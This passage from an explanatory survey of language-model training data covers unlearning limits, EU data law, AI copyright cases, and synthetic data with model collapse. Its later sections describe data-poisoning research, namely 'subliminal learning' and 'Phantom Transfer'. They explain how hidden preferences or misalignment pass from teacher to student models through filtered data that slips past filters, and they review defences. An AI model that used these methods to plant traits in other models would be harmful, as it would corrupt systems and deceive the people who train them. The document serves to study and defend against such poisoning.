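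Unlearning methods are much less reliable at removing the information itself. Rathi and Radford's medical experiments showed that a small amount of fine-tuning could bring it back. Even compressing the model may restore it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. They found that the models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average, but 83% after their parameters were stored with less precision. Unlearning had changed the parameters so slightly that rounding erased much of the change.

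Even retraining without the teacher's notes wouldn't remove a fact that other pages repeat, and a developer can't change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Personal data in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for processing personal data, even if the data are public. Developers usually can't ask everyone on the web for consent, so they rely on "legitimate interests". In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, accepted that this basis can cover training. The developer must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that people's rights don't outweigh that aim.

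The Board also advised that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining people's data from it, by any means reasonably likely to be used, is insignificant. Extraction tests therefore provide legal as well as scientific evidence. If a model holds personal data, people's rights to have their data corrected or erased may apply to it, and current unlearning methods are a weak way to comply.

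In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults. In a preliminary ruling, it accepted legitimate interests as a legal basis for the training, noting among other things that users could object. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this basis for AI development into the GDPR, with an unconditional right to object. It also proposed an exception for sensitive data, such as health details, that remain in a dataset despite efforts to remove them. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve these amendments before they can change the existing rules.

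### Acquiring copies

Copyright disputes about models concern three separate acts: acquiring the works, training on them, and keeping them in the model's weights. In the United States, the main defence is fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying (especially whether it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose), the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's market.

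The outcome of *Bartz v. Anthropic* depended on how Anthropic had acquired its books. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and had also bought and scanned printed ones. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the scanning and the training were fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. The parties settled before the piracy claims went to trial.

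On 20 July 2026 the court approved a payment by Anthropic of $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), owners had claimed 91.3% of the works by April. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 a work for wilful infringement, so Anthropic could in theory have owed about $72 billion after a trial, which helps explain why it settled after winning on the question of training.

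The settlement covers far fewer works than Anthropic downloaded, partly because only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time were eligible. Owners of the covered works gave up claims over past copying and training but kept any claims over what the models produce and over Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. The payment therefore does not license future training, and the settlement sets no precedent. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reported several appeals against the settlement.

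### Training

Alsup called the training highly transformative and compared it to a person reading books to learn to write. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but largely because the thirteen authors suing Meta had failed to support the argument he considered strongest, that a model trained on books might flood the market with competing ones even if it copies none of them. Chhabria wrote that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. Alsup had dismissed the argument about competing books, likening it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing works.

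Neither group of authors showed that a model would reproduce much of their books. In Kadrey, Meta's models could not produce more than about 50 words from any of them. This is consistent with Cooper and colleagues' findings, since a model may memorize almost all of *Harry Potter* but very little of a less famous book. This variation also makes class actions harder, because evidence about one author's books may not apply to another's.

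*Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the first US appeal decision on AI training, went against the developer. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. Ross's contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, taking many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair.

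In the court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that Ross's system was "not a generative AI". The system only returned passages from judges' opinions and wrote no new text. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the court looked beyond the training step to the product's purpose, which was the same as Westlaw's. Ross could have written its questions from about ten million free opinions, but using the headnotes was quicker.

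It is unclear how much this will matter for chatbots. Few chatbot developers set out as openly as Ross did to replace the service they copied from. But Ross never showed its users the headnotes, whereas some chatbots can reproduce protected text. Madigan (2026), writing from the rights holders' side in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argued that the reasoning also threatens generative AI companies. The nonprofit Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the ruling for weakening fair use and misapplying the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Ross has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

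### Keeping works in the weights

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions on whether a model contained copies of the works in dispute. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court held that the model's parameters stored the lyrics, that this storage was a form of copying, and that both the storage and the outputs infringed copyright. German law permits copying for text and data mining, but the court held that this exception covers analyzing works, not storing them lastingly in a model. OpenAI appealed.

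In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London ruled that Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures, was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Getty had argued that the model was an infringing copy brought into the United Kingdom. It had dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place there. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal the ruling on whether the model was an infringing copy.

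The Munich and London courts applied different statutes to different facts. In the Munich case, the model reproduced lyrics nearly word for word, while the London court found that the model in its case contained no photographs. Both findings are consistent with the research, which finds that memorization depends on the model and the work. A general rule that models do or don't contain copies would therefore be wrong in many cases.

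Whether a model's weights are themselves an infringing copy affects the possible remedies. If only the outputs infringe copyright, a developer can add a filter. If the weights are an infringing copy, selling or sharing the model may be unlawful too. Cooper and colleagues point out that US courts can order infringing copies destroyed, which could in principle include a model.

### What licensing would change

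Developers' best argument is that copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts, style and patterns of language that a model mostly learns. A model can help a user write a letter, for example, without reproducing anyone's work. Developers add that nobody could negotiate with millions of website owners, and that only the richest companies could afford to try. Rights holders reply that developers copy whole works to build commercial products, some of which compete with those works. They also argue that they already sell licences, so unlicensed training costs them income.

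US judges disagree about whether a lost fee counts as harm. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the argument because a lost fee is a harm only if the owner was entitled to charge it, which is partly what the court has to decide. The trial court in Ross accepted the argument. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough for that court. On appeal, according to Brinsa, the Third Circuit relied on the harm to Westlaw's own market.

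In 2024 HarperCollins offered its authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 a title for three years of use, split equally between author and publisher. At that price, licensing the works in the Anthropic settlement would have cost about $2.4 billion. This suggests that a large developer could afford to license many books, though a university or start-up probably could not.

A licence makes acquisition and training lawful within its terms, and it usually comes with clean files and a record of who owns them. It doesn't prevent memorization, so the contract also has to cover what the model may reproduce. It also doesn't give the developer the right to use personal details in the text. When a licence expires, the developer can stop using the files for new models, but the old model still contains whatever it memorized. The fee goes to the rights owner, which for the bird-flu notes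 might be the college rather than the teacher.

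## Training on text written by models

Licences for human writing cost money, and the supply of human writing is limited, so many developers also train on synthetic data.

### Is human text running out?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) asked in *Will we run out of data?* when training datasets would grow as large as the stock of public human text. Their 2024 revision put the date between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers trained models on more text than is efficient for the models' size. The research institute Epoch AI summarized the revision under the same title and estimated the stock of usable text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

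The first year of that window is nearly over, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still cites the same range, along with claims by leading researchers that the best public text has already run out. The largest disclosed corpora contain tens of trillions of tokens, well below Epoch AI's central estimate. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes for several of their largest models, so outsiders can't tell how close the limit is. The limit is probably closer in some languages than in others. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content and that the Chinese government now has a plan for national AI datasets.

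Scarcity is only one reason to generate data. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 29 AI practitioners and responsible-AI experts in the United States, held in mid-2024. Practitioners also wanted to save money on collecting and labelling data, to control what the data contained, and to replace documents they could not access because of privacy rules, such as medical records. They had trouble generating data that portrayed underrepresented groups accurately.

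### Four sources of model-written text

A developer can ask a model to write new training text, such as a quiz on bird flu, or to rewrite an existing page, for instance by turning a college teacher's notes into questions and answers. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model, which is often stronger. Model-written text also enters training data by accident when a crawler copies a page and nobody notices that a model wrote it.

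When a model rewrites a human text, the result stays tied to that text and repeats its falsehoods, as Graf's planted brand claims showed. Text that a model writes from scratch depends more on what the model has already learned and tends to produce.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) found that, with large data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than with ordinary web text alone. Rewritten text alone gave no such gain, and textbook-style text generated from scratch did notably worse on its own. Stanford HAI concludes that such mixtures speed up training but don't lead to a better final model than real data. Models trained only on synthetic data have done well mainly when they were small or had a narrow task.

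Web crawls unintentionally collect a growing share of model-written text. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center analysis that ran an AI detector over English pages from Common Crawl. Of 10,000 random pages collected in July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship, and the share had been rising since late 2022. *Creeping AI* (Jassem, 2026) gives a figure of one in three for new pages. Both figures could be right, because a crawl also collects pages that people wrote years ago. But detectors classify text by style, so they can miss edited AI text and misclassify some human prose.

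### How model collapse works

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety when models train over generations on the output of earlier models. In the simplest example, the model is a normal distribution fitted by maximum likelihood to n samples from another normal distribution. This method sets the mean and variance to the values that make the samples most probable. The fitted mean is the samples' average, and the fitted variance is their average squared distance from it. Because samples lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, the fitted variance is slightly too small, on average 1 − 1/n times the true variance.

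Now discard the samples, draw n new ones from the fitted distribution, and fit again. After t rounds, the expected variance is

E[σ_t²] = (1 − 1/n)^t σ_0²

where σ_0² is the original variance. With n = 100, about 37% is left after 100 rounds. Even that average is flattering, because a few lucky runs pull it up: the median run keeps only about 13%. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the average, but the median run still loses nearly two-thirds of its variance. The fitted mean also wanders, and its expected squared distance from the true mean grows to 63% of the original variance.

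Rare values decline the most. In the original distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays the same, only about 0.05% of new values lie above the same threshold. For a language model, the equivalent would be an uncommon disease or a little-used phrase that appears less often in each generation's training text until the model no longer produces it.

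Drawing more samples each round slows the loss. With 10,000 samples a round instead of 100, the expected variance falls by only 1% over 100 rounds. Adding fresh data helps even more because it keeps the variance from falling to zero. If ten of every 100 samples come from the original distribution each round, the same kind of calculation shows the expected variance settling at about 95% of its starting value.

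*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists three further sources of error in language models: limited samples, models that cannot represent the true distribution exactly, and imperfect training. The settings used to generate text can add to the error. A low temperature, for example, makes a model favour its most probable tokens, which removes rare wording from the text before the next model trains on it.

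### Replacing human text or adding to it

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024), published in Nature, brought model collapse to wide attention. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each successor on its predecessor's output. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Performance fell only slightly when the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each round, a result the headlines mostly left out.

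Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that it is unrealistic to assume synthetic data replace older data, since human text remains available as models write more. They analysed linear regression, where the error can be calculated exactly. If each round's synthetic data replace the previous data, the test error after t rounds is t times the error of the first fit. If the new data are added to a growing pool, round i supplies only 1/i of the pool and adds about 1/i² as much error as the first fit. Because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, the total error stays below about 1.65 times that of the first fit, even after 100 rounds, when replacement would have multiplied it by 100. Experiments with small language models and with models of images and molecules showed the same contrast.

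Accumulating data bounds the error, but *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) argues that it cannot make models better from one round to the next. To improve its models, a developer still needs new information, which could come from people or from checking the generated data, for example by running code to see whether it works.

Xie and Hu write that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse, but also that mixed training is stable below a threshold that depends on the task. These statements are compatible only if "collapse" has more than one meaning. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several definitions, ranging from any increase in error compared with real data to error that grows without bound. A small share of synthetic data might cause collapse under the first definition without coming near it under the second.

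The risk of model collapse is greatest when models train only on the previous generation's output. A weak starting model and overly cautious sampling increase the risk. Xie and Hu recommend keeping human data in every round, starting with a small share of synthetic data, and raising that share only while variety and accuracy on rare subjects hold up. Average test scores are a poor warning sign because models can improve on common subjects while getting worse on rare ones. No single percentage of synthetic data is safe in every case. In Kang's experiments, the best share of rewritten text was about 30%, but mixtures with textbook-style text showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts.

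The cases that Xie and Hu discuss come from theory and laboratory training loops, not deployed models. A commercial model could have lost some rare knowledge without outsiders noticing, since they can't see its training data. But developers still have their older crawls and can filter new ones, so they don't need to run the loop that causes severe collapse. I think gradual narrowing is a more realistic worry than sudden failure.

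### Traits hidden in numbers

Synthetic data can also pass on a trait in a single round, without any loss of variety. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had this teacher model continue lists of numbers. They removed the outputs that were not plain number sequences, between 23% and 38% of the total, and kept 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the numbers.

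The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher model without the owl instruction had no such effect. Putting the owl numbers in a model's prompt instead of training on them also had no such effect, which suggests that the numbers contained no readable message about owls.

The same method also transmitted misalignment. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code. Earlier work had found that this makes a model broadly misaligned, so that it gives harmful or hostile answers even on subjects unrelated to programming. They had the model write number sequences and also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary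 teacher models. In another test, the misaligned model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment, discarding 56%, but a student trained on the remainder still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose both models start with the same parameters and the teacher model's parameters then change by a small amount Δ. On any input, its outputs shift by roughly JΔ, where the matrix J describes how each output responds to each parameter. If the student learns to match those outputs by minimizing squared error, its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two changes is then proportional to

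ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher model or at right angles to it, but never away, whatever the inputs are about. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version. The result covers one small step, so it doesn't predict how strong a trait will be after full training.

A model with different starting parameters has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. In the experiments, transfer between different models was weak or absent, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their starting parameters. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found further evidence that accidental features of the shared parameters carry the signal. They added the same random noise to the parameters of both models before the experiment. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and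 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. Noise should have weakened it if meaningful associations between animals and numbers had carried the preference.

### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that the precaution these results suggested, never training a model on data from a related model, is not enough when the data are ordinary text. The researchers instructed a teacher model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer 52,000 general requests very briefly. They discarded answers that matched any of about 100 word patterns related to the target, then had another model check each remaining answer three times for favourable sentiment. The examples that were left looked like training data for short answers. One explained an API, a way for programs to communicate, as "A software intermediary."

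Student models from a different family than the teacher still acquired the preference. The table shows how often GPT-4.1, after training on answers from Google's Gemma 3, named the exact target when asked for its favourite religion, leader or country. Students of an unbiased teacher model almost never did.

| Target | 10% of data removed at random | Filtered by a model that knew the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
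|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Joseph Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Even with information about the target and the method, the filtering model flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Draganov and colleagues call the effect of the strongest defences marginal, which understates the effect of paraphrasing. Averaged over the four targets, paraphrasing cut the rate by about a third in GPT-4.1 and by almost half in the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, though it did not make the data safe.

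The attack's results also varied by student model and topic. In three other student models, the rate was 6%, 74% and 96% for Reagan, and 38%, 40% and 12% for Catholicism. Nobody can yet predict which combinations of model and topic will work.

The attacker also needs to poison a large share of the dataset. Every example in these experiments was poisoned unless stated otherwise. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the attack depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors. Phantom Transfer is therefore a poor way to poison a web crawl, but a plausible one for someone who supplies a complete fine-tuning dataset.

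The preference may have crossed between model families here, and not in Cloud's experiments, because short answers leave some room for meaning while number sequences leave almost none. The informed filter caught one example that began "Oh, love, how dreadful" and another that listed "bin liners", both faintly British, but it may have missed thousands of weaker hints. Open-ended requests, such as for a story, also transmitted the preference much better than requests with few possible answers, which fits this explanation. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations between wording and subjects in pretraining, though they have not identified the features responsible.

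A harmless-looking dataset can carry social prejudice too. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) told misaligned teacher models to assume a stereotype, had them write stories and code, and then removed any reference to the stereotyped group. Training on this material raised student models' scores on a bias test by 14.2 points on average, and stories had a much larger effect than code. That average uses the worst point in each training run, so it overstates what a developer would typically see.

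### Finding and blocking the hidden signal

A filter that checks examples one at a time finds little in such data. Data attribution instead estimates how strongly each example or token pushes a model towards a chosen behaviour, regardless of the text's content. In September 2026, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues tested three such methods on three models, with three favourite animals for each (*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*).

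Weckbecker and colleagues ranked the number data with each method, then trained separate students on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked tenths. A score of 1 meant that the gap between these students was as large as the effect of training on the full dataset, and 0 meant no gap. The best method scored between 0.25 and 1.30 when it ranked individual tokens. When it ranked whole examples, its score was indistinguishable from zero for three of the nine combinations of model and animal. The other two methods had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings. The researchers could not explain why a method worked for one animal and failed for another, so a developer would have to test the method each time.

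"Divergence tokens" are the points where teacher models with different preferences would have written different numbers. A method based on them usually did better on individual tokens, but finding them requires several comparison models with known preferences, which a developer facing an unknown attacker would not have.

Other defences leave the data unchanged and restrict what the student learns. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how a model's probabilities change under a prompt that induces the unwanted trait, then penalized the student during training whenever it moved too far in that direction. This lowered the rate of malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. The effect is larger and more consistent than those shown for attribution, but the defender must know which trait to look for.

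In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that requirement. They fine-tuned copies of one model on several unrelated datasets from the same teacher model and compared how the parameters changed. A hidden trait should change each copy in nearly the same way, while the changes from learning each task should differ. Their method finds the most consistent change. A developer can exaggerate that change to see what it does, then remove it. The method recovered animal preferences in a seven-billion-parameter model without using prior information about what they were. It always returns some change, though, so a person still has to judge whether the result represents a trait or a useful skill.

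These defences have mostly been tested on traits passed between copies of the same model, so they offer little assurance against Phantom Transfer. Asking the finished model about its favourite things exposed the simple version of that attack in every test, but it also gave a false alarm in 30% of tests on a clean model. It was much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

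### What to record about generated data

In 2024, practitioners interviewed by Kapania and colleagues mostly checked synthetic data by looking at samples. Subliminal learning and Phantom Transfer leave little for a reader to see, so developers also need a record of how the data was produced. A November 2024 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked for the generation method and the names of the models used, going further than California's disclosure law.

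The developer needs to record the generating model's name and exact version, the base model it came from, and any later fine-tuning. Without this history, nobody can tell whether a teacher model and a student share starting parameters. The record should also include the full system prompt (the standing instructions given to the generating model), because in both the owl experiment and Phantom Transfer, the trait came from a system prompt that did not appear in the finished dataset.

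To guard against collapse, Xie and Hu recommend logging the models, sampling settings (such as temperature) and filters used to produce each synthetic text, including the order in which the models were used. It would also help to record how many rounds of generation separate the text from its human source, and what share of each training mixture it makes up. Rewritten pages should be stored with the original text and its licence, because rewriting does not remove the source's errors or resolve its copyright status. For crawled pages of unknown origin, the best available record may be the crawl date and a score from an AI-text detector, marked as an estimate.

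Developers should keep the final dataset, the original human text and the outputs their filters rejected. If a teacher model later turns out to have a bad trait, they can trace every dataset it generated and every model trained on those datasets, and retrain from a version that predates the problem.
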